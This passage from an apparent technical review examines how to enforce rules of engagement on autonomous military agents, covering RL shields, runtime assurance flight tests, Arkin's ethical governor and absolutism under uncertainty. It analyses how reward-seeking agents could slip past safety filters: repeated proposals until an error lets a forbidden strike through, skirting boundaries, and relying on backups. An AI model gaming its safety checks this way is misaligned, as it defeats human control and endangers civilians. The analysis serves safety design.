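Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in one to two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 positions. The finished shield has to act before the tank is full, so it stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow could add six litres while nothing flows out.

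A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, so it is a mask that looks ahead. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe action. Post-posed shields work with trained policies, and the agent needs no information about the shield. If a post-posed shield is used during training, the designer must choose whether to penalize the agent when its action is replaced or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield must stay on after training either way, because the final policy may still propose unsafe actions.

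The shield provably never allows a violation if the model is correct. It also provably blocks no more than it has to, because for every blocked action, some environment consistent with the model would make a later violation possible. A crude model therefore leads to more blocking. If enemy fire can push an aircraft off the direct route in the model, the shield blocks that route, however unlikely this is.

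The opposite error, in which the model rules out something that later happens, is worse. The construction counts the game as won in that case, because a shield's guarantees cannot cover events outside its model. Taken literally, it permits every action from that point on. A designer would want to add a rule for this case, such as aborting the mission and alerting a person.

### Shields that permit some risk

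Because an ordinary shield blocks any action with even a tiny chance of leading to a violation, researchers have developed shields that tolerate some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, calculate $p(a)$, the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes action $a$ and then acts as safely as possible. If $p_{\min}$ is the lowest such probability available, the shield permits $a$ when

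$$\delta \cdot p(a) \le p_{\min}$$

At $\delta = 1$ the shield allows only the safest actions, and at $\delta = 0$ it allows any action. Agents with the shield learned Pac-Man and a warehouse task in far fewer attempts than agents without it, and committed fewer violations.

Mission value does not appear in the formula, so raising $k$ cannot unblock an action. In the three-plan example, $p_{\min}$ is zero and the shield blocks the direct route at every $\delta$ above zero. But the limit is relative to the safest option, so it loosens as the situation gets worse. With $\delta = 0.1$, an aircraft whose safest option carries a 0.1% risk may take risks of up to 1%. If damage raises the lowest available risk to 10%, the same shield permits any action, even one certain to break the rule. Jansen and colleagues note that $\delta$ can vary with the lowest available risk, and a designer would need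 to vary it here.

The risks these shields permit also add up over a mission, as they do under any limit on the risk at each step. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that these shields guarantee no overall level of safety.

They also prove that no shield can enforce a limit on the overall probability of violation without sometimes interfering with a policy that complies. In an example with the same structure as theirs, an aircraft is equally likely to be sent to a northern or a southern sector, and each sector has a shortcut that always breaks the rule. The limit allows violations on half of all missions. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one sector complies, but a policy that takes it in both breaks the rule on every mission. When the aircraft is in one sector, the shield has no information about what the policy would have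 done in the other. A shield that permits both shortcuts is therefore unsafe, and one that blocks either shortcut interferes with a compliant policy.

Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A *pessimistic* shield treats every unseen branch as the worst case. It is safe, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as an ordinary shield. An *optimistic* shield treats unseen branches as the best case and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. They also build shields that start strict and use records of earlier decisions to gradually permit more, while always keeping the total risk within the limit. These permit much more than the other safe shields but may need many records.

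The impossibility result matters less for rules of engagement than it seems to. Few authorities would excuse a violation in the north because the agent would have behaved well in the south. If the limit applies to the risk of each complete plan, a planner that makes one decision per mission can avoid the conflict by checking each plan separately.

Noisy sensors create another problem because a shield may misread the state it checks. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), the shield makes an action less likely when the readings suggest it is unsafe, instead of rejecting it. The paper presents this as a way to balance reward and safety. However, a policy that strongly favours a possibly unsafe action can still take it, so the method brings back the trade-off between reward and safety that masks remove.

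### Runtime assurance in aircraft

Aircraft engineers use a method close to shielding called *runtime assurance*. A monitor lets a pilot or a complicated controller fly freely until the aircraft approaches the edge of a safe region, and then a simple backup controller takes over. Automatic ground collision avoidance on military jets works this way. When it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) cites two ASTM International standards, one from 2017 on bounding the behaviour of uncrewed aircraft and one from 2021 on runtime assurance.

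Computing an aircraft's whole safe region is usually impractical. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) instead choose one backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, and continually simulate it from the aircraft's current position. If the turn would finish without breaking a limit, the current state is safe. The safe region found this way is smaller than the true one, since another manoeuvre might work where the turn would fail, but a computer can check it in flight.

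Their system, Guardrails, blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

Here $h$ measures how far the aircraft is from the edge of the safe region, and $\beta$ sets how abruptly control shifts. $\lambda$ rises from close to 0 far from the edge, where the pilot has control, to 1 at the edge, where the backup has control.

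In September 2024, the researchers and the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16. Pilots tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and position. In one test, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, the boundary of a closed area, and the system banked the jet until it flew parallel to the boundary. The pilot then commanded hard rolls toward the closed area for about 25 seconds, but the jet stayed out.

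A pilot ordered to break the limit is a reasonable stand-in for an agent that would get more reward by crossing it. However, there were only 14 test points, all of which Guardrails completed. Even if all of them had tested the geofence independently and under identical conditions, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19%, at 95% confidence.

The jet exceeded its 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails never commanded more than the limit, but the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the modeled ones. The model also treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind. Singletary and colleagues say that the assurances depend on the model, and they suggest preventing the overshoots with a safety margin or a better model of the controls.

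### Whether agents come to depend on the backup

An agent that trains with a backup may never learn to manage without one. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft. They varied the type of backup, the learning algorithm and the feedback the agents received, then tested each agent with the backup on and off. They found that agents sometimes become dependent on the backup.

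The table shows the share of successful attempts for one learning algorithm and one type of backup. In the rows marked "Yes", agents lost a little reward whenever the backup intervened.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with backup on | Success with backup off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
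| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The worst case may have arisen because the training data paired the agent's own command with the reward that followed the backup's correction. The backup slowed the spacecraft whenever it approached too fast, so speeding looked like a good way to dock. Penalizing interventions made dependence on the backup less likely but didn't eliminate it. Among agents trained with the same settings, only some became dependent.

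Hamilton and colleagues ranked agents by how well they did with the backup off, and the best had trained with no backup and a penalty for violations. That test suits a designer who plans to remove the backup, but a designer encoding rules of engagement would keep it on, and training with it then has advantages. In *FAITH* (2026), agents that had not trained with their safety filter earned less reward when they later ran with it, because they had not adapted to its corrections. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment so that the agent learns tactics that avoid needless overrides.

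The filter may also intervene less as the agent improves. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the filter on a drifting car's controller made large corrections early in training and few later. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a filtered agent can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind.

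The agent's dependence on the filter still matters when the filter stays on, because the filter's model may be wrong. An error in the filter usually does no harm if the agent rarely proposes violations, but every error can become a breach if the agent proposes them all the time and relies on the filter to stop them.

### Where the reward still matters

Masks and ordinary shields pass the test for a hard constraint because mission value does not affect what they block. The agent still uses reward to choose among the actions they permit, which makes it likely to find their mistakes. Suppose 20 forbidden plans would each earn more than the best legal plan, and the shield wrongly permits each with a probability of 2%, independently of the others. There is a 33% chance that at least one gets through, in which case the agent will choose a forbidden plan. With 200 such plans, the chance is 98%.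 Multiplying the rewards by $k$ does not change these probabilities. A shield that blocks 98% of forbidden plans can therefore fail on nearly every mission if the agent searches widely enough.

A shield also needs a legal action to fall back on. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that one always exists if the agent starts inside the safe region. But rules of engagement can change during a mission, and a new order can leave an aircraft outside that region. If headquarters closes the airspace at the end of the valley while an aircraft is on the first leg, every available move leads to a violation. The backup turn in Guardrails has a similar weakness, because it helps only if the airspace behind the aircraft is open.

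Two rules can also conflict so that no action satisfies both. A unit under attack may have a duty to defend itself but be able to do so only by firing into an area where another order forbids fire. Masking every action that breaks either rule would then leave the agent with no actions. The masks don't specify which rule should give way, so someone has to rank the rules in advance or have the agent ask a person.

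Even a perfect shield leaves the agent free to do anything just short of a violation. Singletary and colleagues count sustained flight along a boundary as a success, which is right for a test range. But if a government closed an area to avoid alarming a neighbouring state, an armed jet flying back and forth a few metres outside it would defeat the purpose. An agent will fly there whenever that position scores highest among those the rules allow.

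If a designer widens the closed area by ten kilometres, the agent flies along the new boundary. The margin does help with errors, because an aircraft that drifts slightly off course enters the margin and not the original area. To discourage loitering, the designer could add a penalty that grows near the boundary and keep the mask for the boundary itself. A valuable enough mission would outweigh the penalty, so a penalty suits conduct that the authority dislikes but will accept.

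The wording of a rule leaves gaps as well. A mask on "entering the area" may cover the aircraft but not a missile it fires across the area, a decoy that drifts in, or a request for another unit to enter. A staff officer would probably see that the order covers at least some of these, but the software blocks only what its designers described using the facts in its model. A shield whose model contains only positions and speeds can enforce a geofence, but it cannot protect a hospital until designers add information about what the building is, who is using it and for what, and whether anyone has given a warning.

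## How does a rule-based governor check an attack?

Before a robot fires, a rule-based governor turns sensor and map data into statements such as "the target is close to a hospital" and tests them against written rules. Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built an early example at Georgia Tech in 2009. They took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within set bounds. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the larger project, which the US Army funded.

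The governor sits between the software that controls an armed robot and the hardware that fires. If a proposed attack fails a test, the governor replaces it with a non-lethal action and reports the broken rule so that the planner can try something else. In the prototype, the aircraft simply resumes its mission. Because the governor examines only lethal actions, it can stop an aircraft from firing at targets outside the mission area but not from flying into a closed area.

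### From sensor readings to a verdict

An *evidence generator* combines the sensor data, the mission data and the proposed attack into logical statements, which it recomputes every time the controller proposes an action. The rules come from long-term memory, which holds the law of war, and short-term memory, which holds the rules of engagement for the current mission.

Each rule is a record that gives its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin, a description for human readers, a flag that says whether it is active, and a logical formula. For the rule on cultural property, the formula is

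$$\text{TargetDiscriminated} \wedge \text{TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark}$$

An attack breaks this prohibition when both statements are true, meaning that the system has identified the target and the target is near a cultural landmark. A *constraint interpreter* applies the rules in a fixed order:

1. Someone must have authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and military necessity must exist.
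2. The system must have identified the target with enough certainty.
3. No active prohibition may apply. A single one suppresses the attack.
4. At least one active obligation must require the attack.
5. A *collateral damage estimator* must find a weapon and a release point that keep the harm acceptable.

If the attack passes, the *lethality permitter*, which controls access to the weapons, lets it through.

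The fourth test, which is unusual, requires that the mission's rules call for the attack. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot should never kill merely because the law allows it. The test is a strict version of the restrictive drafting convention, under which a commander may do only what the rules authorize.

An obligation doesn't make this governor start an attack that the controller has not proposed. Because the governor mainly suppresses actions, it is also poorly suited to duties that require the robot to act. If a target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor notifies friendly forces to take the target prisoner, but it cannot make the robot look after anyone.

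### A veto and a sliding scale

The estimator starts with the weapon most likely to succeed. It tries every release point from which that weapon would neutralize the target, discards those that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is still too great given the target's military necessity, the estimator moves to a less effective weapon. If no weapon meets these conditions, the governor suppresses the attack.

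The prototype used this table to decide how much harm is too great. Its designers describe the values as purely hypothetical.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
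| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The governor therefore contains two kinds of rule. Prohibitions are hard constraints, because no rating of the target can lift them. The table is a balancing rule, which permits more harm as necessity rises. The depot and market example required roughly this structure. A prohibition on attacking civilians would stop the attack on the market at the third test, and the attack on the depot would go on to be checked against the table.

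Scoring systems separate proportionality from permission to engage less cleanly than the governor does. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) uses a simulated weapon to test a method of weighting ethical attributes, and in that test a higher utility for proportionality makes permission to engage more likely. A weighted score lets a good result on one attribute make up for a bad result on another, which the governor's fixed order of tests prevents.

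The table's designers equate military necessity with the target's priority, so a commander who badly wants a target could raise its rating, and with it the permitted harm. That lets mission value back into the legal test. The table also sets no upper limit on permitted harm at level 5, so a commander who rated two snipers at 5 could get permission for an attack expected to kill 100 civilians.

The search also has a weakness, because it stops at the first weapon with an acceptable result. In the earlier bunker example, if the deadlier bomb were slightly more effective and the table allowed the ten deaths it would cause, the governor would choose it over the bomb that Article 57 requires.

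### The cemetery and the convoy

The designers demonstrated the governor on a simulated uncrewed aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The aircraft could attack enemy soldiers, convoys and tanks, but only inside two "kill zones". All targets had a necessity of 2, so the table permitted only low collateral damage. The designers had the controller propose an attack on every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to check.

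In one scenario, the aircraft detects enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The evidence generator reports a group of soldiers in the kill zone, near a cultural landmark. The prohibition protecting cultural property applies, so the governor suppresses the attack and sends the planner the reason. The scenario re-enacts a decision by the US military not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, which the Associated Press reported in September 2006.

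In the other scenario, a convoy stops with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No prohibition applies to the convoy, and an obligation requires the aircraft to engage enemy convoys. The estimator selects the GBU-12 and searches for a release point. It rejects points where the blast would damage the hospital, because that would break a prohibition. It also rejects points where the blast would damage the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for a necessity of 2. It finds a point that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and the governor permits the attack.

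The estimator never evaluates the missiles because the bomb has already passed the check. In the prototype's invented figures, a GBU-12 bomb has a 90% chance of stopping a small convoy and can harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and can harm civilians up to 20 feet away. If each missile's success is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 59%. Someone applying Article 57 would have to decide whether that makes the missiles a feasible alternative.

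The scenarios also show that the governor's decision can depend on how each rule is translated. The cultural property rule forbids attacks on targets *near* a landmark, although the legal text in the same record forbids attacks on the property itself. The hospital rule applied only when the blast would reach the hospital. If the soldiers had gathered just outside the cemetery wall, the governor would still have suppressed the attack, but a cultural rule written like the hospital rule might have allowed it.

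These demonstrations show that the components work together. The designers did not measure how often the governor permits an unlawful attack or blocks a lawful one, and the simulation gave it accurate facts about the targets. Later researchers have begun to test for such failures. *REBAR* (2026), an ethical benchmark for military autonomy, tested an agent in 215 simulated configurations of varying ethical difficulty. The agent usually accomplished its task but failed to reason about how its actions would affect bystanders, a failure that two chosen scenarios could easily miss.

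### Who can switch a rule off

Staff can use the active flag to turn mission rules on and off without rewriting them, but changes to the law-of-war rules in long-term memory require "two-key" permission. This difference follows the distinction between orders, which a commander can change, and law, which no commander can. Two-key permission makes the law-of-war rules harder to change, but two officers who agree could still remove a prohibition that neither has the authority to lift.

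Arkin and colleagues also describe an operator override that reverses the governor's decision. One person can stop an attack immediately. To release an attack that the governor has blocked, two people must enter codes, ideally the operator and their direct superior. The operator must first read and check off each rule the attack would break, and the system then notifies higher authorities.

The system computes the final decision with an *exclusive or*, so the same override signal turns "fire" into "do not fire" and "do not fire" into "fire". This could be dangerous if the operator presses the override to stop an attack just as new evidence makes the governor withdraw its permission, because the signal would then restore the permission. The two-key check would prevent this only if the software recorded whether the operator meant to stop the attack or to release it.

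The argument for allowing an override comes from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought that a statesman facing imminent catastrophe might have to override the laws of war and bear the guilt. The argument is legally weak because the tribunals after 1945 held that necessity does not excuse breaking the rules. Arkin and colleagues would leave the choice to humans and never to the machine. They do not recommend using the override and suggest that it may be wise to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". That claim is too strong, because a governor without an override can still permit an attack if it mistakes a hospital for a barracks.

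Before launch, the *responsibility advisor* shows the operator each of the mission's obligations and any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training. The operator reads and accepts them one at a time, and types his or her name. In the feasibility test, an experimenter played an untrained user, and the advisor displayed the right rules. The test did not examine whether real operators would read the rules carefully or change their decisions.

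### Checking the whole mission before launch

A governor judges an attack when the controller proposes it. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, instead check the whole mission plan in advance. Their framework grew out of work at the Naval Postgraduate School, including sea trials with underwater vehicles. A planner writes the mission as a graph of goals, and each goal has three exits:

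- *Succeed* leads to the next goal.
- *Fail* covers only a final, irrecoverable failure. After an ordinary setback, the vehicle keeps working on the same goal.
- *Constraint* applies when the vehicle recognizes that continuing would break a rule.

The constraint exit is separate because the right response often differs. A dead engine calls for recovery, while an imminent violation may call for a decision by the commander. A simple strike mission could look like this:

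| Goal | Succeed | Fail | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the area | Ask for approval | Return | Return |
| Ask the commander for approval | Strike | Return | Return |
| Strike | Return | Return | Return |
| Return to base | End the mission | Await recovery | Hold and request orders |

There are seven ways to reach the return leg and three ways to leave it, so the mission can run in 21 ways. A program can check all 21 and confirm that none reaches the strike without approval. If the planner had mistakenly connected the approval goal's constraint exit to the strike, the program would find the error before launch. Brutzman and colleagues can also check that at least one run might achieve the mission's goals. This check would expose a plan that can only stand down. They allow loops, such as repeated searches, if a time limit guarantees that the mission ends.

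The graph contains no reward, so multiplying the mission's value by $k$ does not affect the proof. Brutzman and colleagues present this as an advantage over reward-based methods, which they say risk putting a mission goal above ethical behaviour.

The proof makes a large assumption, that the vehicle can recognize an imminent violation. The mission model records this ability as a property of the vehicle, but the conditions that count as an imminent violation are described outside it, in text and diagrams. In the valley example, an aircraft that recognized the problem only at the far end would take the constraint exit too late. It would need to recognize the danger at the entrance, which requires the kind of look-ahead that a shield provides. The framework also assumes that whoever wrote the plan has already resolved any conflict between ethical priorities.

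The software expresses missions in OWL, a standard language for describing categories and relationships. OWL treats a missing fact as unknown instead of false, and it allows two names to refer to the same thing. Brutzman and colleagues report that the reasoning software sometimes inferred entities nobody had entered or merged two distinct entities. They were exploring another language to avoid this.

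### Rules with exceptions, and newer designs

Don Howard finds Arkin's moral case for autonomous weapons compelling, but in *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* he calls part of the architecture dated. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces the designs that followed, including "consequence engines", which simulate the likely results of several actions and then filter the actions. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combines symbolic rules with a continuous estimate of risk, for robots that handle objects.

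One improvement concerns exceptions. The hospital rule in the 2009 demonstration says that hospitals may "in no circumstances" be the object of attack, and it leaves out the loss of protection under Article 13. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use rules with a default followed by any number of "unless" clauses. When several clauses apply, the last one wins. In this form, the hospital rule could read:

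1. If the target is a civilian hospital, hold fire,
2. unless someone is using it for harmful acts, in which case hold fire and give a warning,
3. unless the warning's time limit has passed, in which case go on to the remaining tests,
4. unless the harmful acts have stopped, in which case hold fire.

The order of the clauses matters. If a programmer swapped the last two, the time-limit clause would take precedence, and once the limit had passed the governor would let an attack proceed to the remaining tests even if the hospital had heeded the warning.

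De Sanctis and colleagues tested nine rules of this kind on a care robot for patients with diabetes, in simulation and on a real robot. They report that the robot followed the rules with negligible delay, and that staff could add or remove rules while it was running. Medical care depends far less than war on facts about hostile people trying to deceive the sensors, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for its use in war.

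Military proposals have focused on who approves an attack and where the check happens. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a "legal interlock" that can allow an action, deny it or escalate it to a named commander. For some classes of attack, several officers' interlocks would each have to approve, so that one compromised component could not authorize force. An aircraft would carry its rules on a dedicated chip. If the aircraft lost contact, its authority would lapse at set limits of area and time. The paper uses a fictional rescue drone as its worked example and leaves the application to lethal weapons for a later paper.

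*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes two-stage designs that combine the approaches of Arkin and the Naval Postgraduate School. Designers formally verify a policy before deployment, and software then checks each proposed action against it.

### Is an "ethical governor" ethical?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that the comparison with Watt's governor is dangerously misleading. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, but a military that builds a governor for its own weapons has a conflict of interest, because impartial rules sometimes favour the enemy. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (2012), he added that the military also writes the rules of engagement and keeps the program secret, so outsiders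 cannot check whether the machine follows them.

Two-key permission and automatic reports are only a partial answer, since the military would install and control both. Matthias wanted independent developers and public code. A military could hardly publish its current rules of engagement, because they would tell the enemy when it will hold fire, but it could let outside inspectors examine the law-of-war rules, which contain no secrets. The military's conflict of interest is a reason to distrust claims about any of the five encodings, since it could as easily choose a penalty or mask that suits it.

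Matthias also told Reisener and Lehr that rules of engagement contradict each other. One rule that Arkin quotes from the Kosovo conflict protects civilians and civilian objects. Another makes enemy aircraft in enemy airspace legitimate targets, which in Matthias's reading includes civilian airliners. The governor resolves this contradiction by checking prohibitions before obligations. The rule about civilians would be a prohibition and the rule about aircraft an obligation, so the governor would hold fire as long as it recognized the airliner as civilian.

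The objection about conscience is harder to answer. Matthias points to soldiers who saved lives under the Nazi regime by refusing orders, and asks what would have happened if the regime had used obedient killer robots instead. Arkin and colleagues, replying to a similar question, say that a robot should refuse unlawful orders, and 59% of the respondents to Arkin's survey thought that autonomous robots should be allowed to refuse unethical ones. But a governor blocks only what its rules forbid. If a regime wrote monstrous rules, the machine would follow them, and nothing in the design would prevent it.

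Matthias is right that this falls short of morality. The governor can still be useful to a force that wants its agent to follow lawful orders, but "compliance checker" would be a more accurate name.

### Words without fixed meanings

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2022) of the US Military Academy at West Point doubts that machines can easily achieve even legal compliance. The law requires "all reasonable precautions" in some attacks, and how strict that rule is depends almost entirely on what "reasonable" means. Before the governor can apply such a rule, someone has to replace the vague word with a test the software can perform. For example, "near a cultural landmark" has to become a distance, and the distance chosen determines which attacks go ahead.

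A rule's meaning also depends on other rules. Schieman's example is the Hague Regulations of 1907, which forbid killing or wounding the enemy "treacherously". Under a US Army field manual, this also prohibits assassination and offering a reward for an enemy "dead or alive", which nobody could derive from the sentence alone. In another example, rules of engagement let soldiers fire on vehicles that seemed to be carrying wounded fighters but lacked the protective emblem. Attacking such vehicles seems to defeat the purpose of protecting medical care.

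Lawyers can do this reasoning before the mission and give the governor only the conclusions. This works best for narrow missions, because an aircraft hunting tanks in two mapped zones needs fewer rules than a patrol in a city. The approach fails in situations the lawyers did not foresee, because the governor has formulas but not the purposes behind them. A designer could have the governor stop and refer unfamiliar cases to a person, but it would first have to detect that a case is unfamiliar.

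Schieman considers another reply, that a commander needs a machine that acts lawfully, whether or not it understands the law. He has some sympathy but worries that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn only "something closely resembling" the ban on attacking civilians. That objection does not apply to the governor, which contains the ban as an explicit rule. An explicit rule makes it certain what the software will test, but someone has to decide in advance what the rule's vague words mean. A trained system could handle more varied cases, with less certainty about which rule it had learned.

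### A planner that keeps proposing forbidden attacks

In the demonstrations, the controller proposed attacking every enemy it found and relied on the governor to block forbidden attacks. Even rare errors by the governor matter with such a controller. If the governor wrongly permits a forbidden attack 1% of the time, and each new set of evidence gives an independent chance of error, a controller that proposes the same attack 100 times has a 63% chance of having it permitted at least once. Some errors, such as a hospital missing from the map, would recur every time, but a camera's classification of a vehicle can change from one moment to the next. A designer could reduce this risk by making each refusal last until a person reviews it.

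The governor's explanations are meant to help the planner find a lawful alternative, but a planner that maximizes reward can also use them to find the most valuable attack that barely passes. The estimator limits this by choosing the release point itself, so the planner cannot place the blast a metre short of the hospital to gain a better shot. The planner still chooses which targets to propose and when.

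Arkin intended the governor to work alongside controllers designed with ethical constraints from the outset, the responsibility advisor, and an "ethical adaptor" that tightens the system's behaviour after a mistake. Such controllers should rarely propose forbidden actions, so the governor would serve as a second check. That check adds little if it relies on the same information as the controller. For example, if both take the hospital's location from the same outdated map, both will approve the strike.

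## Can a prohibition be absolute when the agent is unsure of the facts?

The law forbids attacks on civilians, but software can forbid only attacks on whatever its sensors and maps label as civilian. All five encodings have this gap. If a camera labels 2% of civilians as fighters, a mask that blocks attacks on people labeled as civilians does not protect that 2%, whatever the mission's value.

Training in a simulator narrows the gap a little, because the simulator contains the true identity of every target. A designer can penalize the agent for each civilian it hits, however the target was labeled, and the agent learns to hold back when readings are unreliable. But it learns this from simulated sensor errors, and real ones may be different.

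Seth Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, distinguishes acts that are *objectively* permissible, given all the facts, from those that are *subjectively* permissible, given the agent's imperfect information. The bombing of the refugee convoy in 1999 was objectively wrong, but whether it was subjectively wrong depends on what the attackers knew or could have found out. An agent can follow only a subjective rule, so its designers have to decide how much doubt about the facts they will allow under the prohibition.

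### Zero risk and small risks

In the three-plan example, the detour had a violation probability of exactly zero, which no real flight has. Suppose the true figure is 0.0001. With a penalty of one million, the expected penalty is 100, so the detour scores 70 − 100 = −30 and standing down becomes the best plan. If the target is worth 50% more, the detour scores 105 − 100 = 5 and the agent flies. The penalty is large enough to ground the aircraft over a risk of one in ten thousand, but it isn't a prohibition, because a more valuable target can outweigh it.

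An agent that puts minimizing the risk of a violation ahead of everything else stands down if acting carries any such risk, however valuable the mission. An infinite penalty has the same effect, which Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, calls "Pascalian paralysis". Tarsney adds that if fulfilling a duty has infinite positive value and breaking one has infinite negative value, and every option has some chance of doing each, no option has a defined expected value.

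A designer can avoid paralysis by letting the agent attack whenever the risk is below a threshold, but choosing the threshold is itself a trade-off. Let $V$ be the value of attacking a real fighter, $L$ the loss from attacking a civilian by mistake, and $p$ the probability that the target is a civilian. An agent that simply weighed the two would attack when

$$(1-p)V > pL \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{V}{V+L}$$

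A threshold of 1% corresponds to $L = 99V$, and a threshold of 5% to $L = 19V$. Someone who picks 5% instead of 1% is therefore accepting more civilian deaths in return for more successful attacks, even if nobody states the ratio. A fixed threshold still passes the test for a hard constraint, because it doesn't change when $V$ rises, but it only limits how much doubt the agent can act under and doesn't guarantee that no civilians die.

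Small risks also add up across strikes, as they do across a governor's repeated checks. If each strike has an independent 1% risk of violating the prohibition, the chance of at least one violation in 100 strikes is again 63%. To keep the total risk for 100 strikes at 1%, the risk per strike can be only about 0.01%, the same risk that grounded the aircraft discussed above.

### Jackson and Smith's argument

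Moral philosophers have debated the same choice for human agents. An *absolutist* moral theory forbids certain kinds of act whatever the consequences. Elizabeth Anscombe, for instance, held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, Jackson and Smith (2006) argue that such theories cannot give acceptable guidance to people who are unsure whether an act is of a forbidden kind.

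"Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty", by Jackson and Smith, considers three rules. The first forbids any act that has some chance of being of the forbidden kind, which rules out practically everything because people are almost never certain. The second forbids only acts that are certain to be of that kind, so it almost never applies. The third forbids acts whose probability of being of that kind is above a threshold, and the paper uses an example about two skiers to argue against it.

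Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the only way to save each group is to shoot the skier responsible. The theory requires killing a deliberate attacker to save the victims, but absolutely forbids killing someone who is causing the danger innocently. Suppose it forbids shooting when the chance of killing an innocent person is above 5%, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. The theory then requires shooting each skier, considered separately. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is $1 - 0.96^2$, or about 7.8%, so the theory forbids shooting both.

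Jackson and Smith also imagine a marksman who can hit both skiers with one bullet, to answer a defender who might say that the two shots are separate acts and need not be judged together. Firing that one bullet is a single act with a 7.8% risk, so the theory would allow the marksman to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) applies the argument to the courts. Courts that use any standard of proof short of certainty in millions of trials will almost certainly convict some innocent people. If the total risk were capped instead, jurors who had convicted someone on weaker evidence before would need stronger evidence now. Similarly, if a strike planner had a chance constraint for a whole campaign, the protection it gave people near its hundredth target would depend on the risks it had taken with the first 99.

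Rules about intentions face the same problem, even though agents may know for certain what they are trying to do. The *doctrine of double effect* forbids intentional harm to innocent people but sometimes permits harm that is only a foreseen side effect. Huemer imagines a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender and then claims not to have intended harm to *innocent* people, because the plan would have worked just as well if everyone there had been a soldier. To condemn the pilot, the doctrine has to forbid intentional harm to people whom the pilot had good reason to think innocent, and how good a reason is depends again on probability. A planning agent can likewise be sure that its plan contains no false surrender, but not that the person it is aiming at is a fighter.

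### Replies to the argument

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend the threshold by asking who could object. If the prohibition exists to protect individuals, the threshold should apply to the risk each individual faces. Each skier faces a 4% risk of being killed while innocent, which is below the threshold. The 7.8% is the chance that at least one innocent skier is killed, and no individual faces that risk. Shooting both is therefore permissible, whether with one bullet or two.

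This removes the contradiction in the skier case but not in every case. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, describes a patient who needs three treatments. Each has an acceptable risk of harm, but their combined risk exceeds the threshold, and the patient bears all of it. The military equivalent is a family living next to a target that the air force strikes repeatedly.

Huemer's objection is more damaging. He imagines a soldier in a just war who can use any of three tactics to end the war, each of which would save many more lives than it takes. The threshold is a 10% risk of wrongful death for any one person.

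| Tactic | Highest risk to one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 | Forbidden |
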